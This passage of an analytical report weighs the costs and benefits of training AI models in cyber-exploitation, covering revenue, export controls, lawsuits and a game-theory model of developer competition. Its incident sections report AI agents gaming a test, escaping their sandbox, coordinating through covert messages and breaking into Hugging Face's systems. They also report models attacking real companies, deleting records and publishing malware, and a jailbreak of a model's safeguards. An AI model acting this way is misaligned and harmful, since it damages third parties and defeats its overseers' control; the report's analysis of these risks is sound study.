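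A developer can earn much of this income without targeted training. Daybreak Blue gives customers a general model, and Claude Security began as a product built on Anthropic's public model. Yellow's *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies* reported in June that Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Targeted training adds the most value for customers such as penetration testers, who want complete exploits and few refusals. They may pay more, but they are outnumbered by companies that want their own code checked.

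### Why the training can be cheap

A developer that tests its models for dangerous cyber skills already has much of what it needs to train those skills. A safety test such as ExploitGym checks the model's work automatically, so the developer only needs to feed the results back into training.

A developer doesn't need many tasks. Xiaomi's experiment with a small model used only about 1,000 security tasks, and ExploitGym alone has nearly 900. In the main round of reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's largest model, the security tasks cost roughly $100,000 in total if each cost as much as the other tasks did. A developer that builds its own tasks would pay more, mainly for expert time.

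A model that has trained on a test will get a misleadingly high score on it, so a developer that reuses its safety tests for training has to build new ones or keep some tasks out of training. There is no public proof that any leading developer has trained on its own safety tests, although Millidge suspected that Anthropic did something similar. But the training costs so little that even a modest amount of extra security income could justify it.

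### The argument for giving defenders the skill first

Brockman argued in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*, that existing software is full of vulnerabilities and that within months attackers will have models that can find and combine them. He said defenders can use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman advises companies to give their security teams a capable AI agent now, from OpenAI or one of its competitors.

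This argument depends on attackers getting comparable models soon, whatever the developer does. ECO's *CFO da OpenAI alerta para riscos de cibersegurança dos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Friar, at a summit in Dublin, pointed to Chinese models that do well at security and that anyone can download. In KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that open-weight models could give attackers exploit code once those models catch up with the leading closed ones. In April, open-weight models were less than a year behind. Defenders therefore have a head start of months, which is worthwhile only if they repair enough software in that time.

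Defenders have some lasting advantages. A company can search its own source code for bugs before releasing it, and one fix protects every customer who updates. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing frontier cyber capabilities, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far favoured defenders, both in removing large numbers of bugs and in watching networks for intruders. Developers also benefit directly because they have their own systems to protect. ECO reports that OpenAI has spent weeks simulating attacks on its own infrastructure and uses what it learns to improve the tools it sells.

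### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, has seen AI bug reports change from a nuisance into a help. Curl is an open-source program for transferring data, used in cars, medical devices and much else. In 2025 the project received 185 security reports, and fewer than 5% described real security problems. Stenberg blamed AI for many of the bad ones and stopped paying rewards. By spring 2026, about one report in ten described a vulnerability, and most of the rest described ordinary bugs. In three months the team had found and fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the previous two years.

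Stamos dates that improvement to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 to the public. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview, so defenders evidently didn't need a restricted model to benefit, although stronger models have since helped in other projects. According to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, Mozilla found and patched 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release with Mythos Preview's help. The Indian Express' *OpenAI takes on AI cyber threats with Daybreak* says GPT-5.4-Cyber reportedly contributed to more than 3,000 fixes.

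Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports repairs on an even larger scale. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. A patch is better evidence of a benefit to defenders than a finding, because someone has confirmed the flaw and changed the software.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI looks much worse. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The ledger can't include every repair prompted by Anthropic's models, since Mozilla alone patched more flaws in a single release, and some of the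 reports may have been recent. Even so, the count suggests that maintainers can't keep up with the reports.

Staffing probably explains much of the contrast with Microsoft. Microsoft owns its software and pays engineers to maintain it, while volunteers maintain many open-source projects. Stenberg says that fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick and that most of the effort goes into working out whether a reported problem is real. More reports therefore mean more of this work. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects sends out findings that no person has checked, so maintainers have to check them.

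Reporting a flaw privately to the software's maintainer does not make it more dangerous. But until it is fixed, anyone who finds it independently can still exploit it, and attackers with a similar model may find it easily. The value of the head start therefore depends on how many important flaws defenders repair, rather than only report, before attackers catch up.

AI developers have begun to work on repairs. In June, OpenAI said it wanted to go beyond finding flaws and automate the whole patching process. SecurityWeek reported that more than 30 open-source projects had signed up for help, including curl, Go and Python. Automated patching could do more for defence than another improvement in finding flaws, but Stenberg's account suggests that a model which only writes patches would leave most of the work undone. It would also have to help maintainers identify which reports are correct and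 which flaws matter.

Exploitation skill is the more dangerous part of cyber capability, but it can help defenders decide which bugs to fix first. Epoch AI notes that the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks told Anthropic that Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into serious attacks, which helped them choose which minor bugs to fix. This is the best defensive argument for training exploitation on purpose, but it applies to vetted teams with a long list of bugs, not to the public. It also doesn't show that targeted training is necessary, since Anthropic says Opus 5 learned to write many exploits without it.

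### Government customers

Anthropic had a strong position with the US military before the two sides fell out. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks, where they had been in use since June 2024. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions.

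The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported the formal notice on 5 March. By June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic interprets the law to mean that the designation covers only work done directly under the department's contracts, and that military suppliers can still use Claude for everything else.

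The Pentagon's own National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, was nevertheless already using Mythos Preview, two sources told Axios in April for its *Scoop* (2026). Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it couldn't immediately verify this, and Security Boulevard's headline overstates the evidence by saying that the NSA confirmed it. Days earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported that the White House was discussing wider federal use with Anthropic. Britain's intelligence services also had access through the AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*.

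The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations and that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to adapt the model and support its use. It was unclear whether those engineers took part in live operations. If the report is right, Anthropic supplied a model for attack while presenting it to the public as a way to help defenders. The defenders-first argument doesn't cover this use, though some people would consider it a proper service to a democratic government.

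Such customers are not secure. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that parts of the agency had already lost access to the newer model. The dispute with the Pentagon is also unresolved. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

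The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This creates a problem for any developer of a dangerous model, because the filters and monitoring that make the model safer to sell also give the developer influence over how customers use it. A military customer may want the model's cyber capability without the developer's control.

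So far the direct cost to Anthropic looks small. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and the whole $200 million contract is a little over 1% of that. The indirect cost could be higher if military suppliers avoid Anthropic as a precaution. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons rather than hacking, so it shows what a developer may lose by refusing a government's terms, whatever its model can do. Cyber capability seems to have reduced the penalty by giving officials a reason to keep dealing with a company they had blacklisted.

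### Do the warnings work as advertising?

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to everyone, and critics quickly called the warning good publicity. The Week's *AI arms race* quotes BBC reporters Liv McMahon and Joe Tidy as saying that using fear and excitement about AI has become a hallmark of the industry's marketing. The Economist observed that technology companies usually create buzz around products they plan to sell, while Anthropic had done so with one it planned to hold back. Within weeks, finance ministers from the G7 countries were meeting bank bosses to discuss AI-enabled hacking, a level of attention that few advertising campaigns get.

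A related charge is that developers sell protection against a danger they helped create. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* makes this charge against OpenAI, whose president urged companies to adopt AI defences soon after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, though it grants that he might be right about the threat. In The National Memo's *The AI Boom Will Arrive When Everyone Has To Buy New Antivirus*, the economist Dean Baker suggests that the industry may expect to find its customers among buyers of protection from AI attacks.

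Friar told the Dublin summit that AI companies should sell solutions instead of fear. According to ECO, she also said that a model OpenAI was still testing for safety had scored 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark. That second remark gave defenders useful information and also advertised an unreleased product. Because one statement can do both, outsiders can infer little from a developer's motive about whether its warning is true.

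Anthropic gives similar warnings in its filing for a share offering, where it has some reason not to frighten buyers. Risk disclosures take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages and cover cyberattacks by people who misuse its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But firms routinely disclose every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely the dangers are.

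Independent measurement is more useful. In June, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The size of the jump is uncertain, but even the low end of Mythos Preview's range is well above zero.

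Epoch AI also explains why some sceptics thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several tests were too easy to separate the two models. The difference was clear on harder tests and with the version Anthropic gave its partners, so the exploitation part of Anthropic's warning had a real basis.

Its claim of a similar leap in finding flaws has weaker support. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so defenders may have found more flaws simply because they searched much more. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But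 recognising a flaw in code already singled out is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that those models would have found the flaws unaided.

Curl was a harder test because other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in discovery is probably that it judges severity better and raises fewer false alarms. This helps overworked maintainers, but it would have made a much less exciting announcement.

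It is harder still to say whether the attention brought in money. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 20% in July and its number of business customers by 32%. The Hugging Face break-in happened that month, so it evidently didn't stop the company from growing. But most of those customers may have come for coding or office work and never thought about the model's hacking skill.

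## What does a developer risk by building it in?

Developers of models with strong cyber capability have lost weeks of sales, spent heavily on safeguards and faced legal action, and their models have broken into other organisations' computers. Most of these problems have involved general models rather than versions trained for attack, because they depend on what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. Targeted training makes some of these problems worse, but avoiding it would have prevented few of them.

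### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept selling its other models.

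The department's letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

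Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, though it says government researchers who tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards also found them extremely strong. Even if Anthropic is right about the report, officials had some reason to worry, because someone who finds a narrow way past a filter may later find a wider one.

On 26 June the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The lost sales are hard to estimate, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime.

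The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department based the order on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than the model's parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although it had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

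The reported grounds concern what Fable 5 could do once someone had got past its safeguards, not how Anthropic trained it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and both stayed on sale, so Opus 4.8 may not have escaped restriction because its training left out security tasks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, another general model, to vetted partners. This risk therefore falls on any developer with a leading model.

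### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI chose to delay Astra. When it announced on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical level, it was already dealing with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Together, the two problems led it to slow much of its research. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and did not restart its largest training run until 28 August.

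OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, at first only to selected organisations in its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* promised access "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and to companies that build on its models. Many subscribers had expected access at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within hours for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The restricted stage ended, and by November outside researchers were testing Astra with its ordinary filters on. OpenAI kept tighter limits on advanced security work, which it allowed first for a small group of testers and planned to extend to approved defenders later.

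OpenAI launched Astra less than four weeks after the August warning. We can't tell how much of that time was delay without knowing when the company had originally planned to release it. At the end of September, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1.

The safeguards also add to a developer's running costs. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of its stronger models during training and testing with tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing those runs need. It also warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

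Astra was delayed because of how capable it was, regardless of the purpose of its training. In the same month, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained in exploitation but was still below Critical. However, OpenAI applies its strictest isolation rules to Astra, its cyber models and all other security-related work in its research systems. A developer that trains a weaker model on security tasks under such rules has to pay for protections that ordinary programming tasks might not need.

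### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and data while OpenAI was measuring how well they could write exploits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which is the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them had tasks from ExploitGym that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in OpenAI's own systems that let them exchange messages and get online, and then they searched other companies' computers for information about the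 test.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but thought it would help the other agents.

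Their main aim was to learn how the test scored them. They had already worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would reject any answer they had not obtained with the intended exploit. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and mostly examined a single week in July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important redactions. OpenAI, rather than the investigators, studied how the behaviour had arisen in training. It found that attempts to look for hidden files and test the limits of tools had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

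The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to the California broadcaster KQED. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and getting online without permission. The agents then caused an outage in early July, but the people who dealt with it did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. These supervision failures matter in the legal cases that followed.

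### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, and it found a fourth in August. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

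| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
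| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real |

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Its researchers later reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task. METR is also investigating these cases.

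### Does training for attack make accidents likelier?

Anthropic had experimented with reducing cyber ability in Opus 4.7, and the model still attacked a real company. The research models in both companies' incidents were also not specialised security versions. Developers have to test any very capable model for dangerous skills, so they would still have needed the tests that went wrong even if they had kept security tasks out of training.

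Later experiments suggest that a model's restraint does not depend closely on its hacking skill, and that a developer can increase that skill without making the model more reckless. Anthropic built a simulation resembling the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not train on cyber tasks, did so roughly 30% of the time, as did Mythos 5.1, which is better at hacking than Opus 5. In a comparable OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into systems outside its task 56% of the time, while the more capable Astra never did. However, a model may behave better in a simulation than on a real network, especially if it recognises the test.

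Targeted training creates more opportunities for an accident because the model practises attacks repeatedly, so a failure too rare to notice in testing could become likely in training. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of roughly 141,000, or about 1 in 23,500. If a round of training included 100,000 attempts in an environment that leaked equally often, it would cause about four break-ins. The real rate could be much higher or lower, depending on how well the developer has sealed the environment.

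### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that is not a count of confirmed attacks.

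According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. He also points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single out OpenAI. No court has ruled on the claims.

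California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, each defendant would owe $1.75 million, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost it far more than the penalties.

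Other states had acted earlier. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General announced that a coalition of states had also accused OpenAI of being unable or unwilling to make its products safe. As reported, these complaints all concern poor supervision and misleading assurances. A developer whose model had learned to hack from ordinary programming could face all of them.

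### Have customers, staff or investors reacted?

The evidence on reputation is thin, and it mostly concerns restrictions and accidents rather than training models for cyber capability. Subscribers complained publicly about the wait for Astra, and many users told Anthropic that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic says that keeping Fable users' data for 30 days has hurt it with customers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an analyst's note, called the Hugging Face attack embarrassing and said that OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals.

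The July incidents have not clearly deterred investors. An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that California companies had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. But investors must have committed much of that money before the incidents, so the total is weak evidence of how they reacted.

There is even less evidence about how staff react. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5 by moving staff from other teams. This slowed their previous work, but it was the company's decision, not a staff protest. None of these reactions shows that anyone rewarded a developer for withholding security training or punished one for including it. Few customers could have done either, since they rarely know what tasks a model was trained on.

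### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must always assess four risks, including "cyber offence", which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. They must test for this risk, set the level they will accept, add safeguards, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

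They also have to tell the EU's AI Office how they developed the model, including its training methods and data. Officials might learn from this that the model was trained to write exploits. But developers have the same duty to assess and reduce the risk whether they built the ability in or it was a by-product.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of a model as well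 as its release.

This definition depends on foreseeable harm, not on why the developer trained the model. It also has a large gap, because it doesn't cover attacks in which a criminal closely directs the model and so provides human oversight. The law is therefore better suited to accidents like the one at Hugging Face than to misuse by customers, though the damage at Hugging Face seems to have been far below the law's threshold.

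### Would intent matter to a court?

In most civil cases over a dangerous model, the developer's reasons for training it would matter less than what the developer knew. In a negligence case, a court considers whether the company should have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable care. Strict liability, which can apply to defective products, does not require carelessness. Florida used both theories in a June suit over ChatGPT's safety, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That suit is not about hacking, but the same theories could apply to the developer of a model that helped someone hack a hospital.

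Knowledge has also been important in public nuisance cases. In 2017, a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They were liable even though they had not intended to poison children. Bonta would probably make a similar argument about OpenAI, based on what it knew and its own warnings.

"We did not train for it" is therefore a weak defence for a developer that expected the ability to appear. Anthropic has publicly described hacking skill as a by-product of general training and tests each new model for it before release, so it could hardly claim in court that the skill was unexpected. The defence could also create a further legal risk if it were false or misleading, since California's accusations against OpenAI include deceiving the public.

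Intent could still matter. California allows punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded other people's safety. A developer could cite its decision to withhold security tasks as evidence that it had tried to limit the danger, though good testing and safeguards would be stronger evidence. Training records could count against a developer, since a company that had rewarded a model for thousands of successful exploits could not plausibly deny knowing what the model could do.

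A company's liability can also depend on the purpose for which it promotes a product. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the US Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of encouraging copyright infringement. Merely knowing that some customers would infringe was not enough. If courts applied similar reasoning to AI models, a developer's marketing and choice of customers would matter more than its training tasks. A company that trained a model on exploits and sold it only to vetted testers might face less legal risk than a company that let anyone buy a model that had learned to write exploits by accident.

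However, if published test results and risk assessments help to prove that a developer foresaw a harm, its lawyers may advise it to publish less. The disclosure duties in Europe and California limit this problem, but developers still have a lot of discretion over how much detail to give.

### Costs that have not yet arrived

The US government could extend its export controls much further. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June order, any company offering AI products over the internet might need licences for foreign customers and even for some of its own staff, and that security tools that find vulnerabilities are particularly exposed. The risk is greater for targeted training, because officials can identify a product sold for finding and exploiting flaws more easily than they can measure the same skill in a general assistant. On a narrower reading, the government is concerned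 only with models that have strong offensive abilities, whatever their developers call them.

The worst feared outcome is an attack that kills people or does billions of dollars of damage. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators, describes the July break-in as a major warning and possibly the last. The agents broke into another company's systems only to cheat on a test. A developer whose model did similar damage to a power grid could face enormous claims from the victims and lose its permission to operate.

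Such a disaster could come from any sufficiently capable model. Targeted training would make one somewhat more likely if it improved the model's performance in the last steps of an attack. The greater danger probably comes from the specialised versions' low refusal rate. Someone who stole an approved customer's access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would meet far fewer refusals than someone who stole a Daybreak Blue customer's access to Sol. The difference would matter much less if the thief stole the model's parameters, since they could then train the refusals away.

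## How does competition change the choice?

A developer deciding whether to train its model on security tasks also has to guess what its rivals will do. If it decides against the training and a rival goes ahead, it may lose security customers without making anyone safer. If no developer does the training, they all avoid much of the legal risk and the cost of safeguards, and none takes customers from another. A simple game-theory model shows how the decision depends on the size of the legal risk and safeguard costs, and on what each developer expects the others to do.

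### A game with two developers

The payoffs in this game are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to train on security tasks or abstain, without knowing the other's choice. If both abstain, each gets 3. If one trains alone, it gets 4 and the abstainer gets 0. If both train, each gets 2, because they split the extra customers and both pay for the training. Any developer that trains also loses c, which represents legal trouble, delayed releases and lost trust. Each cell below gives A's payoff first.

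| | B abstains | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − c |
| A trains | 4 − c, 0 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If B abstains, A gets 4 − c by training and 3 by abstaining, so training is better when c is below 1. If B trains, A gets 2 − c by training and 0 by abstaining, so training is better when c is below 2.

When c is below 1, training is therefore better whatever the rival does. Both developers train and get 2 − c each, although each would get 3 if both abstained. When c is above 2, abstaining is always better. When c is between 1 and 2, each developer does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

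Suppose A thinks B will train with probability q. A can expect 4 − 2q − c from training and 3 − 3q from abstaining, so it should train if q is greater than c − 1. That threshold is 20% if c is 1.2 and 80% if c is 1.8. A false rumour could make both developers train, leaving each with less than 1 instead of 3.

The game leaves out by-product capability. Suppose a developer that abstains while its rival trains gets 1 instead of 0, because its general model is good enough to keep some security customers. Training is then better only when c is below 1, whatever the rival does, and the range of c in which developers copy each other disappears. With by-product capability, a developer loses less by abstaining, but everyone else also benefits less, because the abstainer's model can still write exploits.

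Mutual restraint is harder to sustain with more developers. Suppose c is 1.5, one rival that trains is enough to take the abstainers' customers, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of abstaining. A developer with one rival should abstain, but a developer with seven should train, because there is only a 48% chance that all seven abstain.

The payoffs also exclude effects on people outside the companies, so the best result for the two developers isn't necessarily the best one for the public. If a hospital suffers a break-in, the table doesn't count its loss unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay for it, in which case it is part of c. Defenders who would have used the models to fix flaws may also lose if both developers abstain.

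### The releases of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released models with strong security skills in most months of 2026 from April onwards.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex, trained to identify vulnerabilities |
| April | Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| May | Opus 4.8, security tasks withheld | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version |
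| July | Opus 5, security tasks withheld | |
| August | | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber (5 November) |

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber the same year and later added security versions of two Gemini 4 models.

Both companies had started training models for cyber work before April, so the table is not simply a series of moves and countermoves. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws in 2025, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify them two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.4-Cyber quickly in response to Mythos Preview, since making a finished model refuse less takes much less work than building a new one, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

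The companies have cited what rivals will soon be able to do to explain why they restricted a model or hurried to supply defenders, but in the statements cited here, none of them gives a rival's release as its reason for training on security tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected many other models to gain the same ability. OpenAI's executives have said that attackers will have capable models within months, and have pointed to Chinese models that anyone can download. Google compared its model's scores with those of its competitors.

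There is better evidence that developers react to one another when they decide on access. Anthropic's rule on using Fable 5 to find flaws depends on what other models can do, so a rival's release can loosen it. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, gave its model GLM-5.3 to selected partners first. Baptista and Chen noted in Reuters that its announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. An AI governance researcher told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing a model's parameters.

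Developers also compete on published scores. Beren Millidge warned in April that labs could start competing on hacking tests. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with a CyberGym score slightly above those of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits the warning, although developers advertise their scores in most subjects.

Neither of the two US companies has kept a clear lead for long. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a second model weeks after Mythos Preview became the first to complete an attack on its simulated company network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on that network, ahead of Mythos 5. Rivalry could explain such close results, but so could two companies independently using similar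 methods to build better coding models.

Anthropic's decision to withhold security tasks from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 doesn't fit the basic game well. OpenAI was training for exploitation at the time, and in the game, abstaining is then the right choice only if the penalty is above 2. By-product capability explains the decision more easily. Opus 5 became very good at finding flaws anyway, and Anthropic could offer Mythos to customers who wanted more.

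### Have open-weight models caught up?

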